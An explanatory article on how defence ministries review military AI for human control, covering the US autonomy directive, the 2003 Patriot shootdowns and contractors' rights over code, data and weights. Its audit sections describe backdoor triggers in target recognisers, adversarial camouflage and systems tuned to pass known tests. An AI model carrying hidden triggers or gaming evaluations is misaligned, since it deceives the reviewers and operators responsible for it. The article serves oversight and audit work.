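# Government technical review of defence AI: checking human control and access to contractors' algorithms

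## What reviewers must establish and what contractors hold

In a government technical review of defence AI, a defence ministry's own officials examine a military system that uses artificial intelligence while the system is still in development. They study its design and test results to establish that people will stay in control of it and that it has safeguards against malfunction. Japan's Ministry of Defense set up a separate review for this purpose in its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), and the United States and Britain have policies with much the same aim. Such reviews are difficult everywhere because most of the evidence belongs to contractors, the companies that develop or supply all or part of the system, and they do not always want to show it.

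Suppose a ministry is developing an armed drone. A recognition model marks certain vehicles in the camera feed as military, and an operator at a ground station sees the marks and can approve or cancel an attack over a radio link. An official has to decide whether that operator is in control. She would want to know how the model behaves on vehicles unlike those in its training images, how many seconds pass between a mark and a launch, and what the drone does when the link drops. The company that built the drone can look most of this up, but the official has only a demonstration flight, slides and whatever the contract entitles the ministry to see.

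### Three checks on one drone

In a legal review, lawyers ask whether the armed forces could use the drone in accordance with international and domestic law, for instance whether the concept allows for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. They can begin with a plan on paper. In a technical review, AI specialists ask whether the design and test results show human control and safeguards against malfunction, and they must review the drone again as its design changes. In test and evaluation, test engineers and military units run trials of the drone and judge the results, both before and after it enters service. In Japan, legal experts review a project before it starts, and the ministry's own AI specialists review it at milestones up to the start of operations. The U.S. Department of Defense's standard for trials is that a weapon has shown its performance and reliability "under realistic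 conditions".

These checks depend on one another. The lawyers may have approved the drone on the assumption that the operator can call off an attack, but only someone who has studied the design knows whether the cancel command arrives before the missile launches. Design choices also matter legally. According to an article in Just Security, unrepresentative training data can make a system misidentify targets systematically, and a badly designed screen can push operators toward one answer. A drone can also pass its trials for the wrong reason, for example because the test range had no civilian lorries on it.

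### What human control means

Human control is the ability of operators and commanders to understand, direct, stop and answer for what a system does. Official wording varies. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces to Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36. In 2013 he applied the phrase to individual attacks and linked it to adequate information about the context, a positive action by an operator, and accountability of the people who plan and carry out the attack.

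Engineers and lawyers also describe human control in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when a drone waits for approval before it attacks. A person is "on the loop" when the machine can select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override it, according to the definition quoted by DiNapoli (2026) in *The End of the Loop*. "Out of the loop" means no human input or interaction. The terms are useful but can be somewhat misleading, because changing one setting can move an operator from in the loop to on it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, make this point about loitering munitions, which may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. They want oversight to be based on a system's behaviour rather than its label.

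An abort button on the ground station is very little evidence of human control, because it works over a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. The button is likely to be least dependable when the drone is acting most on its own. War on the Rocks describes an American project, CODE, in which one person supervises a group of unmanned aircraft that rely more on their autonomous features as the electromagnetic environment becomes more contested.

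*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contains a scoring scheme for cyber weapons that can easily be applied to other systems. A system scores 0 for override if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort needs a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 only if a designated operator can abort at any time. A separate score for time runs from 0, where an action becomes visible and irreversible at the same moment, to 1, where hours or more separate the two. The drone with a jammable link scores 0.5 for override and, if only seconds separate mark and launch, close to 0 for time. The scheme also adds such scores into a total, but the paper reports finding no published study that would justify particular weights, so the separate scores are more useful than the sum.

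*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats enough time for the operator to take in the information and decide as a condition of meaningful control, but acknowledges that taking this time conflicts with the military advantage of acting quickly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without understanding how the system had classified the target. Such accounts come from reporting on Israel's operations in Gaza and are disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin argue that early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds per strike are likely incorrect.

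Their own experiment is better evidence on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft to classify as friendly or enemy by wing and tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young adults from nine countries. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice by eye, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups stuck to a wrong answer against correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of trials, though some of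 them may have just trusted their first look.

The result is encouraging about trained people, but it comes from a survey rather than a wartime ground station, and the set-up could not detect operators who fail to act because the machine raised no alert. For the official, the result means that the value of an "approve" button depends partly on who presses it and how they have trained, which she cannot learn from the source code.

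Some writers doubt that a person must always be able to step in. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that forces can permissibly deploy some systems that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. If he is right, what people know before launch matters more, and so does evidence about the design.

### What "the algorithm" consists of

An official who asks for "the algorithm" may confuse the contractor or let it hand over very little. In conventional software, the code sets out what the machine does, but in machine learning much of the code sets out how the model learns. The model's behaviour comes from the data and from its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which, together with its structure, determine its output. The design information consists of the code, structure, weights, data, design documents and test records, and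 its parts are useful to different people for different reasons.

| Part of the drone's AI | What a reviewer could learn | What a competitor or enemy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Which errors the developers penalised, and how they chose the final version | The recipe, without the years of trial and error |
| Model structure | What goes in, what comes out and how the components connect | Design ideas; knowledge of which sensors the drone depends on |
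| Weights | How this exact model behaves, including failures that ordinary tests miss | A working copy; a way to calculate camouflage that fools it |
| Training data | Which terrain, vehicles and civilian objects are missing | Expensive labelled images; a list of what the drone has never seen |
| Surrounding software | Confidence thresholds, delays, lost-link behaviour, the path of the abort command | Control logic; openings for a cyberattack |
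| Logs | What the operator saw, what she pressed and how long she took | Tactics, sensor performance and weak spots |

No single row is enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the structure, the settings and even the starting weights. An official who has seen only the images therefore knows only what the drone might be bad at. Seeing only the training procedure is not enough either, but it can expose a questionable choice early. Their example is Facebook, where around 2017 a ranking formula for the news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. The drone's equivalent might be a setting that penalises a missed tank far more heavily than a false alarm. Cen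 and Alur also call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, so officials should expect resistance when they ask to see it.

The trained model is what will run on the drone, so its behaviour is the best guide to what the drone will do in service, but it does not show why the developers made their choices. Logs help investigators reconstruct a trial or an accident, but only if somebody switched logging on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that some of the evidence closest to an event, such as the activity inside the network as it processes an input, exists only briefly and that operators rarely save it. They also warn that a supplier's unannounced update can make an earlier result impossible to reproduce. Officials therefore need the version number along with the test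 report.

### Documents, black box, white box

An official who has only documents reads the design description, a summary of the data and the company's test reports. She can learn what role the designers gave the operator, where the training images came from and what the drone is supposed to do when the link fails. She cannot tell whether the drone itself matches the documents, but they help her decide what to test. If every image came from a forest, she should ask for desert trials, because a model trained on forest images may misidentify desert vehicles, one of the failure scenarios that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe.

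With black-box access, a reviewer can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see inside it. She can show the recogniser desert lorries, tanks under netting and school buses, cut the radio link, and time how long an abort takes. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, and argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. The results come from the actual system, and she can reuse the same test after the company redesigns the model. But Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that none does. The tests are also unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular signal. On a battlefield, the trigger could be a painted mark that makes a tank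 vanish from the operator's screen. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets the official's specialists examine the code, weights and other internals. They can calculate which small changes to an image will fool the recogniser, whereas a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. They can look for signs that the model recognises the tank itself rather than the muddy track around it, and they can trace the abort command through the software to the weapon release. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a network's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis at scale is an open problem. Examining the code also cannot show how operators treat alerts when they are tired and have already handled many that night.

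Definitions of white-box access vary. Cen and Alur's typically leaves out the training data, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's includes it, and Casper and colleagues put source code and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A contract that grants "white-box access" without listing the items covered could therefore lead to a dispute. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by pairing each level of model access with an amount of information, from black-box with minimal information, through partial "grey-box" access, to white-box with comprehensive information. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators of civilian AI companies' leading models had only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

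### Why contractors refuse and why ministries ask

Contractors worry first about trade secrets, because anyone who gets a model's weights gets the product without paying to develop it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) links growing secrecy about data and model structure to competition between AI companies. Some companies also say that inspection is unnecessary. When lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the backdoor problem counts against it.

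The ministry shares the contractor's concern about security, because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen, possibly by the army that the drone is meant to fight. Licences are a third obstacle and are harder to overcome. The contractor may have built its recogniser on another company's model under terms that forbid disclosure, or may have access to that model only through an interface. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it most common in practice for firms that use someone else's model to have logs and settings but no weights or training data. Such a contractor cannot hand over the weights or training data even if it is willing to.

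The state, however, answers for what the drone does. The company that writes the test report also wants the sale, and the armed forces may have to maintain the drone or explain an accident years after the engineers have left. By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. The declaration is not legally binding, but it provides that relevant defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI. The Japan Times reported that the effectiveness of Japan's guideline depends on how much companies disclose of the AI data tied to intellectual property. Whether a ministry can insist on disclosure depends on its data rights, the legal permission to use, copy or share a contractor's technical data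 and software.

More access is not always better for the ministry either. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes most governments as having persistent trouble building and keeping the necessary expertise, and weights are of little use to an office where nobody can analyse them. It seems wiser for reviewers to decide what they need to find out, then request the items that would help them do so. To learn whether the operator can abort in time, the official needs the control software, the logs and a few days with the drone, but not the weights. To look for a hidden trigger in the recogniser, her specialists need to work directly on the weights.

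## Weapons reviews and the US directive on autonomy, from 1977

Governments had a duty to review new weapons long before any weapon used machine learning. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that has joined the treaty and studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Japan and Britain are parties. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under its own rules, which date from 1974.

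The article is a single sentence, and it leaves each state to decide who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether to publish the result. No international body checks the reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews advises buyers not to rely solely on a manufacturer's opinion that its weapon is lawful. That advice is hard to follow for a weapon with a learned component. A drone may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a town, so to judge whether it is unlawful in "some or all circumstances", reviewers must know where its recogniser fails, and the contractor has most of the records that would show this.

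Article 36 gives reviewers no express power to demand those records from the company, because it places a duty only on the state. The state has to get access through its domestic law or its contracts. It can also refuse to adopt a weapon it cannot assess, but that threat is probably weak when there is only one supplier or during a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It launches interceptor missiles either on a crew's order or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot.

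The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Tornado inquiry in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew's display showed one heading straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it hard for them to check the identification with anyone else. The inquiry listed several contributing causes, including very broad criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile and training that had not focused on spotting false alarms.

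In the Hornet case, the system's automatic setting mattered more. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution, but switched them to ready on an order from headquarters. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched at once.

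In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between Patriot units and other sensors. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

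A reviewer who checked only for a human approval step would have passed the battery that shot down the Tornado, because people made the decision to fire. To find the fault, the reviewer would have needed the battery's criteria for classifying targets, which are design information, and some idea of how the crew would respond to a false alarm.

### How a weapon passes through Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced it with a revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to the department's own offices and armed services, and covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends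 targets to a headquarters may therefore fall outside the directive, even if its recommendation leads to a strike.

An office with a new weapon first has to classify it. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" does not. The armed drone from the previous section is semi-autonomous while its operator approves each vehicle. If it also has a mode in which it searches an area and attacks any tank it finds, it is an autonomous weapon.

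Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if they cannot, break it off or get more input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Both kinds also go through verification and validation (checks that the system meets its specification and its users' needs) and realistic trials, which must include an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers have to look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational trials, any change to the system needs appropriate new checks that critical safety features still work. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives,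 so it does not demand the lowest possible risk.

Unless they are exempt, autonomous weapons then need a senior review, in which three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For most projects, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so the officials have a design to examine. They must verify, among other things, that the design includes what operators need to exercise judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

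Three officials must approve the weapon again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. The first approval relies on design features and plans, but this one requires demonstrated performance. By then the department must have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow human judgment, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

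Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode; operator-supervised weapons that engage objects such as missiles to defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks; operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way; and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

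Legal review is more important for the many counter-drone weapons that could qualify as supervised defence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete these reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so the final deadline may differ. Such a deadline limits the lawyers' time but does little to speed up a contractor that is slow to supply the information.

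### What the 2023 revision changed

In its press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09*, the department attributed the revision partly to changes in the world and partly to its own requirement to update directives periodically. The revision kept much of the 2012 text, including the phrase about human judgment, but some of the smaller changes matter to a technical reviewer.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
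|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack new targets by itself | No separate rule; an intended autonomous mode leads to senior review unless exempt |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Bases and crewed platforms; the weapon may not select people as targets | Deployed uncrewed vehicles as well; the weapon may engage only objects |
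| Inspection | No auditing requirement | Technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

The 2012 directive prohibited an armed drone from picking a new target if the enemy jammed its link, so an official could check compliance with a yes-or-no question. Under the 2023 text, the official has to find out whether the department intends the drone to have an autonomous mode. If it does, three senior officials decide whether that is acceptable. This is more flexible and suits a war with heavy jamming, but it removes a clear rule that engineers could test.

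The auditing requirement is the most useful addition for officials who want to inspect how a system works. Hardware and software must have "appropriate" technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, extend this requirement to design procedures and documentation. But the directive is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff. It gives officials a good reason to write audit rights into a contract, but they cannot enforce the directive against a company whose contract lacks those rights.

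### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Neither public version of the directive requires a human operator to be in the loop, though officials often describe the policy as though it did. In June 2026 a defence official told a reporter that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Both versions define weapons that attack without further human input and set out a senior review for approving them, which would be unnecessary if every weapon had to wait for an operator.

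The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for legislators updated in March, states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It explains "human judgment over the use of force" as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which need not include manual control. The service's separate note from March 2026 states that requiring this judgment does not mean such systems operate with a human in the loop. A commander can meet the requirement by studying the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

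The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the primer, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot approve each interception. But this flexibility leaves a technical reviewer with no number to check against, such as a minimum time to cancel an attack, so somebody has to set one for each system.

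The official's claim could still fairly describe much current practice, and practice can change without a new directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts these with today's systems, in which a person initiates the action. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official again said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a phrase that doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

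### Reviews and waivers out of public view

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The services may have been cautious and built only exempt weapons, or programme offices may have avoided a procedure they did not understand. The absence of reviews alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Little is known about what has happened since. In 2023, a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2019 statement is therefore too old to show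 that the review is unused today, and no public case shows how strict it is.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised the directive for letting the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The objection has some merit, because a service is most likely to want a barely tested weapon when the need is urgent.

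Supporters of the directive reply that it made an unclear process usable. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote in 2022 that many people in the department were confused about the policy and that some wrongly took it for a ban. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group of government lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy and is a co-author of the West Point experiment on automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the approval requirements had not changed. He said the working group would "put the paper package together" for the senior officials.

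The reply is convincing about the years when nobody used the review, but it does not answer the complaint about waivers. A better answer is that the waiver clause, as worded, covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive require testing and separately instruct the services to carry out legal reviews. On a plain reading, a waived weapon therefore still needs testing and a legal review, although the 2012 text was clearer about the legal review. The waiver removes the requirement that three senior people outside the programme confirm that the work is good enough.

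The defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and adds provisions on legal reviews to an existing reporting duty, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### The directive's status in late 2026

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still in force when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026. President Trump ordered a new version in June. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have become public by November 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. An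 unpublished revision may exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would contain. The new directive must fit a policy of faster adoption, under which AI systems are to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is close to the engineering sense of human control, but a person who can only correct a system after an attack has less control than one who can prevent the attack. The policy also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

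Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not too worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could put the central role of human decisions into law. A Senate defence bill, as it stood in June, would have done part of this by forbidding the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and by writing some of the directive's testing rules into statute. It did not define that judgment, so it would have kept the directive's main ambiguity.

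Legislators should at least hear about a revision. Under laws that the Congressional Research Service lists, the Pentagon must do the following:

- notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons for it;
- send those committees a comprehensive report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons;
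- notify Congress of any waiver.

These are duties to inform Congress, not the public, after a decision has been made. They do not give legislators a veto over a weapon.

Before each approval, the three senior officials must verify that a weapon's AI is, or will be, consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 efforts in that plan were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The officials can still sign, but part of the standard they check against is unfinished. The office in charge is also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised positions filled as of February.

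### The Political Declaration of 2023

No treaty sets a stricter standard for autonomous weapons. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, but the United States, Israel, Russia and others were opposed. The forum, which works by consensus, agreed to spend two more years on proposals that may or may not be binding, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

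The US-led Political Declaration mentioned in the previous section, which the State Department issued on 9 November 2023, is the nearest thing to an international rule on inspection. Its commitment that defence personnel can audit methods, data and documentation closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principle of "traceable" AI, so it added little for American officials. It does give other governments an agreed list of what their reviewers should be able to see.

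The declaration is non-binding and has no procedure for checking whether governments comply. Companies are not parties to it, so an official can cite it when asking for a contractor's training data but cannot use it to compel disclosure.

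## When a government may demand a contractor's software

An American official who wants to see a company's source code must usually rely on the contract. Two standard clauses in the Pentagon's purchasing rules set most of the terms for products developed for the government rather than the general market. *252.227-7013 Rights in Technical Data* (2025) covers recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings and test results. *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) covers software, which it defines to include source code, algorithms, design details and flow charts.

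### Who paid for development

Under both clauses, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid to develop the item.

| Who paid | Name of the rights | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change or publish the material for any purpose |
| The government and the company | Government-purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights | Use it freely inside government; share it for government work under non-disclosure terms, but not for commercial use |
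| The company alone (technical data) | Limited rights | Use it inside government, but not to manufacture the item; share it outside only in a few cases |
| The company alone (software) | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it; share it outside only in a few cases |

The five-year period starts when the parties sign the contract that requires the development, so it may be nearly over by the time a weapon enters service. The company still owns its work. Boeing, for example, kept ownership of technical data that it delivered to the Air Force with unlimited rights, according to Justia's summary of *Boeing Co. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020).

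The government gets unlimited rights in some technical data regardless of who paid. This applies to test data and analyses produced for a contract, if the contract specified that work, and to data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation or training, except detailed manufacturing or process data. The rule on test data is very useful to a technical reviewer. If the contract for the armed drone specifies desert trials of a recogniser that the company developed with its own money, officials can show the results to any expert, even though they cannot freely share the recogniser.

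The two sides can negotiate other terms. If the government has only limited or restricted rights and wants more, the company must enter talks promptly but does not have to agree. The government may not accept less than limited rights in technical data or restricted rights in software.

### Why commercial software is different

The software clause does not cover commercial software. Broadly, this is software of a kind that people use for non-governmental purposes and that a company sells or offers to the public. The Pentagon normally buys it under the seller's ordinary licence, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the users' needs. Since the 1990s, Congress has wanted the armed forces to buy more commercial products, and a company with thousands of customers has little reason to show its code to one of them. Under the purchasing rules, the seller does not have to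 provide technical information that it doesn't customarily give the public, except about modifications the government paid for. Officials can try to negotiate for more.

A reviewer's access to an AI model depends on the licence. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the reviewer can download and study them like anyone else. If the developer sells access only through an interface, the reviewer may get little more than a user's manual and a way to send queries. A licence can also restrict how the armed forces use a model, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

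Companies have an incentive to call a product commercial, and the definition leaves room for argument. It includes products that need only a "minor modification" to meet the contract, such as a change that does not significantly alter the software's non-governmental function. Suppose a company sells software that counts cars for city traffic departments and retrains it to find tanks. The company could call the change minor because the code may be almost identical, but an official could reply that finding targets is a new function. Whether the change counts as minor determines whether the official starts from the Pentagon's standard rights or the company's licence.

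### Rights, delivery and outside experts

The government might have unlimited rights in a program's source code and still not have a copy of it, because the clauses only set out what it may do with material. The contract also has to list what the company must hand over, generally in a contract data requirements list, which names each deliverable. If the list for the drone includes only a working program, the company can deliver a file that runs but that nobody can easily read.

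Permission to show the material to an outsider is a separate matter. Ministries often need outside help with AI. Foster Garvey's *DoD adopts final rules* explains that, before the current rules, a company the Pentagon hired to oversee a programme could not see another contractor's restricted material unless one of two narrow exceptions applied. The Pentagon finalised a rule change on such access in the Federal Register (2013).

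Officials can now show such material to an adviser that the clauses call a "covered Government support contractor". The adviser must be hired mainly to give the government independent advice or technical help in managing a programme. It must not have ties to the programme's main contractor, that contractor's direct subcontractors, or any direct competitor of either in the products concerned. The company that owns the software gets notice and can require the adviser to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The adviser may not reverse engineer the software for purposes outside its oversight work.

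A university laboratory could probably qualify if it has the right kind of contract. The rule excludes engineers who work for a rival, even though they may well know the most about a particular type of recogniser. That loss of expertise seems justified, since a company would otherwise have good reason to fear that a reviewer would copy its work.

### One drone, several sets of rights

Officials are supposed to apply the funding test at the lowest practicable level, so one aircraft can contain software under very different terms. Suppose the state paid for the drone's flight software, including the code that handles lost radio links and abort commands, and the company paid for the recognition model. The company trained that model from another firm's commercial base model, a general image model that others can adapt.

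| Part | Likely rights | What the ministry's reviewer may do | Which outside experts may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Unlimited | Read, run and change the source code, if the contract requires its delivery | Anyone, subject to secrecy and export rules |
| Recognition model | Restricted, if weights count as software | Run and examine the delivered model, within the limits on copies and computers | Approved advisers, after notice to the company |
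| Company-funded training images | Probably limited | Study them inside government, if the contract requires their delivery | Approved advisers, after notice to the company |
| Tests that the contract specifies | Unlimited | Use the results for any purpose | Anyone, subject to secrecy and export rules |
| Commercial base model | The seller's licence | Whatever the licence permits, perhaps only sending queries | Whoever the licence permits |

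The reviewer can check the abort command fairly easily, because the state has its widest rights in the flight software. A hidden trigger is harder to look for, since it could come with the base model, whose weights the ministry may have no right to inspect. The contractor may also lack permission to hand over the recognition model's weights, because they are an altered version of the base model's.

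Under the software clause, a contractor needs written approval from the government's contracting officer before it builds another company's copyrighted software into a delivery, unless it has obtained suitable licence rights for the government. This gives an official one early chance to ask about the base model and insist on a different one.

### Where weights fit badly

Neither clause mentions weights or trained models. Both were written for programs and drawings, and applying them to a neural network raises several problems.

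It isn't clear whether weights count as software. The definition of software includes related material that would allow someone to reproduce or recreate a program, which is a good reason to include weights, since a recogniser cannot recognise anything without them. But the definition excludes databases, meaning collections of recorded data that a computer can process, and a file of several billion numbers also fits that description. Training images are easier to classify because they look much more like a database than a program.

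Whether weights are labelled technical data or software could matter a lot, because the government has unlimited rights in technical data necessary for operation, and the software clause has no matching rule. An official could therefore argue that weights are technical data and that the drone cannot operate without them. The company would answer that the weights are software or, failing that, detailed process data. Neither argument is obviously wrong, and the two main recent court rulings on markings do not settle the question.

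Retraining makes the funding test harder to apply. With ordinary code, the parties can often point to the files the government paid for. But if the ministry pays for a week of extra training on its own images, the training may change nearly every weight in a model that took the company years to build. The ministry could call the result jointly funded and claim government-purpose rights in all of it. The company could say that its model already existed and that the ministry bought a small adjustment. The parties should settle this in the contract before the training starts, because nobody can separate the two contributions afterwards by inspecting the weights.

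The limit of one computer at a time is a more practical problem. A reviewer may want to test the recogniser on a million altered images, which would normally require running copies on many processors at once. Restricted rights permit this only if the contract allows it. The government has to remember to ask for that permission, though companies may agree readily because testing doesn't expose the model to a competitor.

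### Challenging a restrictive marking

Under the software clause, a contractor that wants to restrict the government's use of its software must list that software in an attachment to the contract and mark it on delivery. The usual ground for a restriction is that the contractor paid for at least part of the development. It can add items to the list later only if it has new information or left them out by mistake, and only if the omission would not have materially affected the choice of contractor. The government may presume that it has unlimited rights in any software delivered unmarked, though the contractor normally has six months to ask to add a missing marking.

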